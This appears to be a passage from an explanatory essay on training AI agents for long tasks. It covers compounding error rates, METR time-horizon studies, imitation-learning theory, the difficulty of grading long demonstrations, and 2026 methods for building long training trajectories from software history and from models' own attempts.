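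METR's trials on open-source projects come closer to ordinary work. The context there was public and well organised, but agents still made poor use of it. In the 18-issue study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the maintainers' automated tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none ready to use, though four had passed those tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three fell short of the project's documentation standards. METR thought that instructions written for each project, with good examples, might help close the gap, so the agent may partly have needed someone to point out which conventions mattered. In the 2026 study, maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, and METR again concluded that many that pass automated tests would not be accepted.

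Missing context might only slow an AI down, as it slowed METR's contractors, in which case rising time horizons would make up for it. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, offsetting a fivefold slowdown would take about 16 months, and an 18-fold one about 29 months. This assumes that the AI finds out whatever a contractor would. But when the knowledge is in somebody's head, contractors have an advantage because they can notice that something is odd and ask. In 2025 METR saw little of that behaviour in AI agents. Even when the instructions mentioned a manual, agents typically guessed at the commands first and opened the manual only after an error. An agent that cached the invoice balances would see no error, because the page would load quickly and the tests would pass. The company would learn of the problem only when its largest customer called.

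## Errors in long demonstrations and the difficulty of judging them

A record can contain all the context behind a project and still teach a model badly, because the people who did the work made mistakes. Suppose each step of a demonstration has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. The share of demonstrations without a single fault is then 0.99 raised to the number of steps:

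| Steps | Flawless demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A developer who kept only flawless examples would lose a tenth of the 10-step ones and almost all of the 1,000-step ones. The paid workers in *AI 2027* could record 40,000 six-month projects a year. Even if each project had only 1,000 steps, about two of them would be flawless. More careful experts would help, but for half of the 1,000-step demonstrations to be flawless, they could make only one mistake in about 1,400 steps.

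The same calculation applies to an agent doing the work. If it fails at each step with probability p and cannot undo a failure, it completes n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that is 98% reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. Raising its reliability to 99.9% extends that to about 690 steps.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord, an Oxford researcher, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Success then declines with length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

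P(success) = (1/2)^(t / h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model implies that high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 52 seconds. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

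Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which on Ord's curve implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps in which failing any one step fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

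However, a model that doesn't divide tasks into steps fits about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. If the rating is the human time, the agent's chance of success is h / (h + t). This is METR's curve with b set to 1, and it predicts an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A good fit to the half-life model is therefore weak evidence about how agents fail.

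By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that adds a second number, k, to the model:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t / h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Every agent had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while the figure for humans was about 0.37. For workers who all have a one-hour horizon, the differences would be:

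| | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| Human (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

A lower k raises the predicted success rate on long tasks but shortens the tasks an agent can do very reliably. With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on three-second tasks. METR's data cannot confirm such an extreme figure. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the new one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

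### Whether the failure rate really falls during a task

Ord had warned in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could make an agent's failure rate seem to fall over the course of a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the rest are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent would succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. A constant failure rate across all tasks would give 34% on the two-hour tasks, so the rate seems to fall, although it never changes within any task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so nearly all its successes on longer tasks are on easy ones.

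Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves behind the k of 0.6 fit a constant or a rising failure rate within each task equally well. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated attempts and found no evidence of a falling rate. The rate appeared to rise for several leading models, but this result disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

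Even the reanalysis depends on the assumption that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with long calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. The 48-step version began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, was about 31 percentage points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

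The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. In a repeat of the experiment, the chance of a mistake somewhere in steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when those were the last steps and 13.4% when the task continued to step 48.

This was one kind of puzzle, done without tools or feedback, so the size of the effect may be very different in real agent work. But the result shows that p in (1 − p)^n need not stay the same as a task grows. A developer who measures an agent's reliability on short tasks and uses this formula to predict its reliability on long ones may be too optimistic.

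### Why imitators drift

Copying an expert creates another problem because demonstrations show only the situations the expert got into. A driving model trained on a careful driver has examples only from the middle of the lane, so if it drifts towards the kerb, it has no examples of steering back. In the billing migration, a model might copy tables in the wrong order and leave thousands of invoices attached to customers who don't exist in the new database. The migration leader never made that mistake, so her record doesn't show how to fix it.

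Two roboticists, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell, worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a task, with each step costing at most 1, and T is the number of steps. The imitator's error rate, ε, is how often it departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert reached. T is squared because the imitator has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. If ε is 0.01%, the bound allows one extra bad step in a 100-step task but 100 in a 1,000-step task. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected numbers of bad steps would be 0.01 and 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which imitators do this badly.

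Their remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The imitator attempts the task, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the imitator and repeats. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from any single mistake with a small, fixed loss. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

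Doing this for a migration would take much more work. Before saying what to do in week seven, the expert would have to understand everything the model had done in the first six weeks. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, and each round of a six-month task could take months.

### When length stops mattering

The squared bound seems to imply that long tasks need far more demonstrations than short ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is not always so. They proved that simple imitation, without DAgger's extra rounds, can achieve

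J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where J is now a total reward instead of a cost. R is the largest total reward available, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of behaviours the learner can choose between, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps does not appear. Penalising −log p at each step, as language-model training does, limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the task, so there is no separate error to add for every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators trained on a given number of demonstrations did no worse when the tasks got longer.

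Several conditions have to hold:

- The model must be capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise |Π| grows with the length of the task.
- The total reward must not grow with length. A migration that simply succeeds or fails meets this condition, but a job that earns a separate reward at each step does not.
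- For the fast rate in the formula, the expert must always act the same way in the same situation.

If the expert's choices vary, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step also has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length.

Even in the best case, n is the number of whole demonstrations, so a 1,000-hour task would need about as many as an eight-hour task, and each would cost 125 times as much. At 10,000 demonstrations, the longer task would cost $1 billion and the shorter one $8 million.

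Real models seldom represent an expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error can then grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, even if the model could have learned to imitate the expert well. Adjusting the penalty helps only up to a point, because every method that adds up penalties token by token has this limit. Another method avoids the limit but requires an impractical amount of computation.

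Rohatgi and colleagues list some likely causes of the mismatch, including a model that is too small and an expert who had information the model lacks. The engineer who refused the cache because of a promise made on a call had such information. Missing context therefore makes individual decisions harder to predict, and it can also do more damage as a task gets longer.

### Showing how people recover

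If a model that learns by imitation is going to make mistakes, its training data should show how to recover from them. Suppose a worker gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting fault, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 37%, compared with 0.004% if the worker repaired nothing. Keeping only flawless demonstrations would remove every example of noticing and repairing a mistake.

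A useful example of recovery includes the mistake, the first sign of trouble, the search for the cause and the repair. Suppose the migration leader notices in week three that two sets of totals disagree by a few cents, and spends the next few days investigating. Those days may be the most instructive part of the record, but they are also what she would be most likely to cut from a tidy account of the project.

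A developer can keep the mistake in the record without teaching the model to repeat it by setting mₜ to 0 for the faulty step, as developers often do for tool output. The model then reads the mistake but learns only from what followed. This requires finding the faulty step, which is hard in long work because the symptom may appear weeks after the cause.

METR read transcripts of failed attempts for its 2025 paper on time horizons and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while an older one repeated actions that had not worked. The newer models still struggled without clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

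Bad demonstrations that nobody corrects can do great harm. Men and colleagues tested this in their crafting world by writing up the same tasks in different styles. The good demonstrations planned each step and then made the best choice. The bad ones skipped the planning and picked items directly, often choosing poorly. The amount of data and training stayed the same. With only good demonstrations, the model's average success per attempt across short, middle and long tasks was 79%. Adding bad ones had these effects:

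| Training demonstrations | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad in equal numbers | 68% | 9% | 1% |
| Twice as many bad as good | about 45% | near 0% | 0% |

The model could still do many of the short tasks, but its success rate collapsed on the middle and long ones. The drop is larger than (1 − p)^n predicts. If a typical short task takes three steps, a 68% success rate implies 88% reliability per step, which would give 41% success on a seven-step task rather than the observed 9%.

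The bad demonstrations in this experiment consisted of poor choices throughout, so the result gives little guidance about competent work with an occasional mistake, and none about mistakes that someone corrects. It doesn't justify discarding every imperfect record.

Men and colleagues partly undid the damage with a method that resembles DAgger. The model attempted short tasks, and a stronger teacher model showed at each point what it would have written instead. For the model trained on equal numbers of good and bad demonstrations, success rose from 9% to 35% on medium-length tasks and from 1% to 12% on long ones. The teacher could already do the tasks well, but developers have no such teacher for tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

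### Judging work that takes months

Bad demonstrations have to be recognised before they can be removed. A program can compare a short maths answer with the correct one immediately, but the most revealing check on the billing migration may be an audit long after the project ends. The migration also has to succeed in several ways, since a leader can deliver correct bills on time and still leave behind a system that nobody can maintain.

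Luck makes the outcome harder to interpret. Suppose careful migrations go badly 5% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time. If a developer compares one of each, the chance that both go well or both go badly is 86%. When the outcomes do differ, the careless migration looks better about a third of the time. Reliably detecting the difference from outcomes alone would take more than 400 migrations of each kind, or over 800,000 hours of work if each took 1,000 hours. A developer therefore has to judge how people did the work as well as how it turned out.

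Automated tests are the cheapest method and give the same result every time, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. METR's reviews of AI-written code showed that work can pass the tests and still not be ready to use. A test also misses any error that appears after it ends, so a one-minute test cannot detect an invoice balance that goes out of date after an hour.

A rubric lists qualities for people or models to score, including ones that a test can't measure. How well this works depends on who does the scoring. In METR's study of its own repository, maintainers' scores agreed far more closely than outside contractors' scores did. Even maintainers can be inconsistent with past decisions. In METR's later study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

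A longer rubric covers more of what matters but gives judges more to disagree about. If two judges agree on each of ten qualities 90% of the time, and agreement on one quality is independent of agreement on the others, they agree on all ten only about 35% of the time.

Milestone checks judge each part of the work before the next begins, which can stop an early error from spreading. In Zhao's calculations, giving the model the correct value after step 24 and presenting the rest as a new task brought its errors on steps 25 to 48 back to about the level of a short task. But this requires a verified intermediate value. A migration has a few, such as matching totals after each batch of customers, but it has no verified answer for which team to move first.

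Milestones also let developers salvage faulty demonstrations by keeping everything up to the first fault. But with one fault per 100 steps, the average demonstration would run for only about 99 steps before its first fault, so a developer who collected 1,000-step projects would end up with mostly short examples.

Model graders can read an entire record quickly and apply a rubric to every step, but a modest error rate does more damage when good work is rare. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. If 80% of attempts at a short task are good, 97% of the attempts it passes will be good. If only 5% of attempts at a long task are good, that figure falls to 32%, and most of the training data selected this way would be bad.

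Good writing can also hide poor work from a grader that sees only the final product. The judge in Li and Chen's comparisons, for example, sometimes preferred an untested rewrite of a research idea to the version the researchers had carried out. Letting a grader run the code or inspect the database would help, but it would make grading slower and more expensive.

### Contractors who use AI

Even a demonstration that passes every check may not be the expert's own work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which said its contracts forbid the practice and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done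 it.

Training data made by AI is not always harmful. Developers deliberately use millions of synthetic trajectories, but they know which ones are synthetic and can choose the model that makes them. When a contractor secretly uses AI, the developer pays an expert's rate for something a model could have produced and treats it as human judgement. The next model may then learn the mistakes the expert was supposed to correct.

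Contractors' use of AI is difficult to detect. Internal instructions obtained by Cox told reviewers not to use AI-detection tools because "they are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead. Signs included repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and finishing very quickly. The instructions also told reviewers not to reveal what had made them suspicious, since that would help contractors hide their use of AI.

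Those signs would be less useful for a six-month project. Reviewers know roughly how long it takes to rate a chatbot's answer, but they would have little idea how long a particular migration should take. A contractor could also do most of the work and have AI write only the notes explaining each decision. Those notes may be the most valuable part of the demonstration, and reviewers would find it hard to tell a plausible invented reason from a real one.

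Some bad data is deliberate. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose or picking one at random. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating responses. That may be right for short ratings, since many honest raters can outweigh a few dishonest ones. But a 1,000-hour demonstration would usually come from one person, and having a second expert do the same project for comparison would cost the developer another $100,000.

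## Building long examples from software history and from models' own attempts

Hiring a second expert to redo a six-month project is expensive, but some long projects already come with an answer to compare against. Open-source programmers have published the history of their work, change by change. An AI developer can restore a project to an earlier state, ask a model to make the next few changes, and compare the result with what the programmers did. Nobody has to spend months producing a demonstration, so the main expense is computing time.

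### Chains of linked pull requests

*daVinci-Agency*, released in February 2026, describes a way to do this with groups of related pull requests. It draws on 61,810 pull requests from nine repositories, including those of the scientific Python libraries NumPy and SciPy. A program looks for pull requests whose commit messages or review comments refer to earlier ones. For instance, number 21 might improve a feature that number 15 introduced, with unrelated work in between. The program joins up to five of these into a chain.

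A language model then turns each pull request into an assignment. It reads the real change and describes the aim, the files involved and the general logic, but leaves out the code and the names of functions. The first assignment also includes an overview of the whole chain.

GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, works through the assignments in order. At stage t it starts from

Sₜ = Bₜ ⊕ Δₜ₋₁

where Bₜ is the repository as it stood before the real change, Δₜ₋₁ is the model's own edits from the earlier stages, and ⊕ means applying those edits to the repository. A clumsy design in the first stage can therefore cause trouble in the third. (By then the real repository usually contains the programmers' version of the earlier change too, so the model may be building partly on their work.)

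GLM-4.6 also grades each result, comparing it with the real change and giving it a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.8, the grader explains what is wrong and the model revises its work, up to three times. Attempts that still score below 0.8 don't go into the training set. The final set has 239 examples, which average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls.

### What the 239 examples changed

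The next step was to fine-tune GLM-4.6 on these examples and compare it with copies fine-tuned on other data. The comparison uses an average score across several benchmarks, including the five described here. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from Python projects, with tests to check the fixes. Toolathlon tests long tasks that involve many software tools, and τ²-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. SciCode tests scientific programming, and DS-1000 tests data-science programming.

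| Fine-tuning data | Examples | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon | Shop | Airline | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.608 | 0.157 | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.441 |
| Linked chains | 239 | 0.632 | 0.231 | 0.707 | 0.597 | 0.475 |
| Chains in date order | 600 | 0.616 | 0.213 | 0.472 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 0.166 | 0.120 | 0.590 | 0.465 | 0.315 |
| SWE-smith | 66,000 | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.373 |

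The linked chains raised the average from 0.441 to 0.475, although the airline score fell. About four-fifths of the gain comes from a small number of tasks in two tests, Toolathlon and SciCode. Toolathlon rose from 0.157 to 0.231, or eight more successes in 108 tasks. SciCode rose from 0.062 to 0.154, or about six more of its 65 problems. SciCode also rose after training on single pull requests and on SWE-smith, so its improvement probably has little to do with chains.

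The comparison with SWE-smith is weaker evidence about length than it seems. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a way to make short programming tasks in bulk, largely by putting bugs into working code, and produced 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. The training examples came mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was weaker than GLM-4.6. SWE-smith's own 32-billion-parameter model had reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified after learning from such examples. GLM-4.6 fell from 60.8% to 40.4% after training on them, almost the same score, so it may have learned to work like a weaker agent. It also had far more opportunity to change, because with the training settings that *daVinci-Agency* lists, 66,000 examples adjust the model about 2,000 times, compared with seven or eight times for 239 examples.

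Training on single pull requests cut the SWE-bench score from 0.608 to 0.166. Something else about those examples, or the amount of training, probably caused the drop. The lack of chains is an unlikely cause because SWE-bench tests fixing one isolated problem.

The chains in date order are a better test of whether the links matter. They join pull requests that followed one another in time, whether or not one built on another. They did worse overall than the linked chains, but the whole difference comes from the two customer-service tests. On the other four tests, they averaged 0.389 and the linked chains 0.386, so there is little sign that the links themselves helped with programming and tool use.

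There is some evidence that longer examples help. In another comparison, extending the successful chains with further pull requests raised the average example length from 59,000 to 85,000 tokens, and scores on SWE-bench and τ²-bench rose by up to 8% in relative terms. Weaker models benefited much less: three models from the Qwen3 family gained between 0.004 and 0.012 on average from the same 239 examples.

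All of these experiments used fine-tuning. GLM-4.6 could already program and use tools, and 239 examples, about 20 million tokens in total, may have been enough to bring out habits it already had, so the result doesn't show how much long data a model needs in pretraining to acquire those habits.

### Agentic mid-training

Developers who want to teach such habits earlier can add many trajectories to mid-training, a practice known as agentic mid-training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a version for software that mostly uses existing pull requests instead of having a model redo the work. It arranges the contents of about ten million pull requests in the order an agent might have followed: the reported problem, the full text of the relevant files, and then the edits. A language model adds a summary and replaces uninformative commit messages such as "fix" with descriptions of the change. This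 produced 68.6 billion tokens. Another 3.1 billion came from about 74,000 attempts by GLM-4.6 in working copies of repositories, where it could run tests and see the errors.

Mid-training on the rewritten pull requests raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.0% to 46.4% when the model was then fine-tuned on SWE-smith examples. With better fine-tuning examples, the score rose only from 56.6% to 58.2%. Good fine-tuning data can therefore replace much of what this mid-training supplies, at least on short programming tasks.

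The rewriting also makes the work look easier than it was. The list of relevant files comes from the finished change, so the imaginary agent never opens the wrong file. *daVinci-Dev* also discards pull requests longer than 32,000 tokens, which are fewer than a tenth of the Python pull requests but probably include many of the largest pieces of work.

In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed agentic mid-training for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Real searches cost money and often fail, so the team used cheaper substitutes. In the first stage, a model wrote exercises based on Wikipedia and stored web pages. Some exercises require finding a fact hidden among irrelevant documents. Others require a plan that separates what the agent can look up now from what it has to narrow down first.

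The second stage added tool use by having a model invent tools and their replies, which produced large numbers of practice exchanges. Chu and colleagues found this too expensive and too unreliable for long searches, since the invented replies have to stay consistent over dozens of steps. They instead built a local imitation of the web, with its own search engine and all the evidence needed for each question.

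The questions are deliberately hard, with the evidence for each spread over many pages. One question asks for a record-pressing plant about 360 km southwest of the city that hosted the 2016 Olympics, and adds clues about an outbreak of disease, the founder's name and a record with only 500 copies. The answer is Vinil Brasil. University-level annotators with half an hour per question found the answers to 47% of them.

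After the same kind of fine-tuning, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8 on four tests without the mid-training and 47.4 with it. The biggest gain, from 26.8 to 38.8, was on BrowseComp-ZH, which tests searching the Chinese web. Most of that gain came with the tool-use and long-search stage. The score fell by one point on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Chu and colleagues don't say how many tokens they used in total.

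### Turning trajectories into exercises

In *TrajLong* (October 2026), Peng and colleagues used, with permission from the people involved, records of agents helping real people with software and office work. The coding records average about 83,000 tokens and 52 tool calls, and the web-research records about 66,000 tokens and 16 tool calls. To protect privacy, the researchers removed every record that named a prominent company, involved internal documents or seemed to concern a confidential project. Those records were also the most likely to show how people use a workplace's private context.

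Much of a trajectory is material the agent read rather than wrote. Training only on the agent's own words would use about 23% of the tokens in the coding trajectories and 10% in the search trajectories. Peng and colleagues instead turned the trajectories into exercises and trained on every token. In these exercises, the model had to find a particular passage among similar ones, combine facts from different points in the work, or state what a file contained after a certain edit. The researchers could check the answers about files by replaying the edits one by one.

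They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of these exercises mixed with 30 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and books, and then fine-tuned it. For comparison, they trained a copy on the original trajectories.

| Training before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 24.2% |
| Original trajectories and ordinary text | 53.6% | 35.9% |
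| Exercises and ordinary text | 54.4% | 36.4% |

The model trained on the original trajectories already showed most of the improvement. Rearranging them added less than a point on these two tests and 2.7 points on a test of financial research. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model trained on the exercises did slightly worse than the one with no mid-training. The comparison also has no model trained on the ordinary text alone. That text included more than nine billion tokens of code, so the trajectories may account for only part of the 11-point gain in programming.

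Other developers make trajectories a smaller share of the mixture. In *MidTool* (2026), a recipe for teaching tool use, about 420,000 trajectories make up 9% of the mixture.

### When a trajectory doesn't fit in the context window

Records of 83,000 tokens fit in the context windows of current models, but some trajectories do not. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take an agent about 12 hours. A program collected papers from leading conferences, and an agent wrote a marking scheme for each from the paper and its official code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then attempted the reproductions without that code, and the researchers kept thousands of its better trajectories.

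To train on trajectories that were too long, they cut them into overlapping pieces:

piece i = [p, steps tᵢ to tᵢ + L − 1]

Here p is the opening of the trajectory, which contains the instructions and the reading of the paper, and L is the number of later steps that fit after it. Every piece begins with p so that the model always has the instructions. Neighbouring pieces overlap so that each includes some recent history.

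For example, a 500,000-token trajectory might be split to fit a context window of 128,000 tokens. If the opening takes up 28,000 tokens, each piece has room for 100,000 tokens of later work, and with an overlap of 20,000 tokens the trajectory becomes six pieces. The later work in the fifth piece begins 320,000 tokens after the opening. When the model trains on that piece, its context includes the instructions and the current work, but none of the 320,000 tokens in between.

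Training on these pieces raised the average score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research, from 38.6 to 55.9. The agent also worked for an average of 733 turns instead of 115, and nearly nine hours instead of an hour and a half. Cutting up trajectories can therefore teach persistence well. Training on the pieces also resembles real use, where older steps drop out of the agent's context and it has to rely on files and notes.

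This method is less suited to decisions that depend on something in the middle. If a model learned from the billing migration this way, the piece covering week six would include the original assignment and perhaps the events of week five. It would leave out what happened in week two, the reason the plan was dropped, unless someone had written it down and the leader had looked at it again.

### Why the chains stop at five

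A model that makes its own training examples can supply only the successes it is able to achieve. *daVinci-Agency* gives low success rates as the reason for stopping at five pull requests. If successes are independent, the chance of finishing a chain shrinks with length in the same way as an agent's chance on any long task:

| Success on each pull request | Chain of 5 | Chain of 10 | Chain of 50 |
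|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 1 in 120 billion |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

GLM-4.6 solves roughly 60 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At the length of these examples, it would take about 50 pull requests to fill the million-token record imagined earlier for the billing migration.

Retrying each stage until it succeeds would help a lot if the model could eventually complete every stage. With a 60% chance of success per attempt, a chain of 50 stages would take an average of 83 attempts. But GLM-4.6 could already revise its work three times at every stage. If the first attempt and each revision had had an independent 60% chance of success, 88% of five-stage chains would have succeeded, and there would have been little reason to stop at five stages. More likely, some pull requests were too hard for GLM-4.6 however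 often it tried, or its earlier edits made later stages harder.

Selecting for success also changes which work ends up in the training data. Suppose half of all chains consist of easy pull requests, each with a 90% chance of success, and half consist of hard ones, each with a 40% chance. Easy chains would make up 69% of the successful ones if every chain had one stage, and 98% if every chain had five. So as examples get longer, those that pass selection are less likely to contain the difficult decisions that a developer wanted them for.

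The limit eases as models improve. If a model's success rate on each pull request rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing a chain of 50 rises from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13. A model can also help raise its own success rate. GLM-4.6, for example, improved slightly by learning from its own best work. How far developers can take this depends on what other sources they have for successful examples that the model would rarely produce by itself.

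### Getting longer successes

Real solutions can help a model succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail. GLM-4.6 had this kind of help, because the assignments named the right files and the grader was given the real change. But the model may learn to rely on hints it won't have in ordinary work. A grader given one solution may also mark down a good alternative, although this one was told to accept any change with the same effect.

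Training directly on the programmers' own changes, as *daVinci-Dev* does with its rewritten pull requests, avoids the limit on difficulty because a model can be trained on solutions it could not have written. Those changes also seem to add useful variety. A 72-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning scored 47.1% on SWE-bench Verified after mid-training on GLM-4.6's attempts alone, and 54.8% when the Python pull requests were added to the mid-training data.

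*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) also argues for real material. In a controlled comparison, models trained on SWE-smith's synthetic tasks did slightly worse than models trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection. The paper takes this as a sign of diminishing returns from purely synthetic data. Such a small difference between two collections is fairly weak evidence for that general conclusion, but it does show that more synthetic tasks don't necessarily help.

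A developer can also have a model attempt a task many times and keep the good attempts. If a model completes a long task 1% of the time, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. When good work is this rare, the filter is very important, because even a fairly accurate model grader passes more bad work than good. *daVinci-Agency* also tested training without a filter. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on all of its attempts cut its SWE-bench score from 0.608 to 0.090 and its Toolathlon score to zero.

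Some methods can use less strict selection. *daVinci-Dev* included GLM-4.6's failed attempts, three-quarters of the total, in mid-training because they show realistic errors and efforts to fix them. The later fine-tuning used only attempts that passed their tests.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, found that failed attempts in the training data need not ruin fine-tuning either. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong open model, attempt 1,535 tasks twice each, and kept 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts. On a sample of 100 tasks, the model passed only half the time. If the sample was typical, more than two-fifths of the attempts they kept were failures. Training on the kept attempts still raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, from 41.6% to 55.8%.

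The same researchers lengthened tasks they had already built. Once a task works, an agent proposes a further requirement that serves the same goal and depends on the earlier results. The agent might add conflicting evidence or require a better method than the one that solved the original task. The finished trajectories average 53 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for nine other collections that the researchers tested in the same way.

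Chained maths problems rely on the same idea, but Zou and colleagues took more care to ensure that the parts belong together. They also had a separate agent attempt each new task to check that the materials didn't reveal the solution. In one kind of failure, the supplied files already contain the function the agent is asked to write, so it only has to change a number. When they found such a shortcut, they rebuilt the task.

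Building new tasks from finished ones can make a collection repetitive, since each new version keeps the subject and goal of the old one. Zou and colleagues try to prevent this by having a planning agent look for kinds of work that the collection doesn't yet cover. But the planner is also a language model, and may miss the same kinds of work as the models that write the tasks.

When a better model is available, a developer can have it produce the training examples. Liu and colleagues' agent, which learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories, averaged 55.9 on PaperBench, compared with 69.8 for Claude. After reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 62.6 and beat Claude on eight of the 20 papers, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit its student's. But the company with the best model has no stronger teacher and would have to rely on people or on its own model's rarer successes.

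Learning from one teacher also narrows the range of examples. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) notes that early attempts to imitate stronger models lacked diversity and covered too few of the situations the student itself gets into. Several teachers would add some variety, but they may have learned from much of the same public text and have similar habits.

### Why software comes first

Programmers already keep the records that these methods need. Their changes have dates and often refer to one another, and version control can restore the project to any earlier point. Much of the work is text, a computer can run the result within minutes, and the programmers' own solution is available for comparison. There is also plenty of material, since *daVinci-Dev* estimates that public repositories contain about 300 million pull requests.

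Even in software, turning those records into working tasks is difficult. Instructions for setting up old code are often unclear, and some projects need special hardware. SWE-rebench, an automated effort to build such tasks, produced 21,336 from 3,468 Python repositories, or about six per repository.

Some of the 2026 work goes beyond programming. Chu and colleagues' agents do web research, and Liu and colleagues' agent reproduces scientific papers, although most of that job is programming. Zou and colleagues started from real work in 25 professional fields, including chip design, physics and astronomy. Their trained model also completed more of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of automating office work, improving from 5.5% to 17.2%. But the training tasks all take place on a command line, and each needs a result that a program can check. These requirements suit an astronomer's data analysis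 much better than the meetings in which astronomers decide what to observe.

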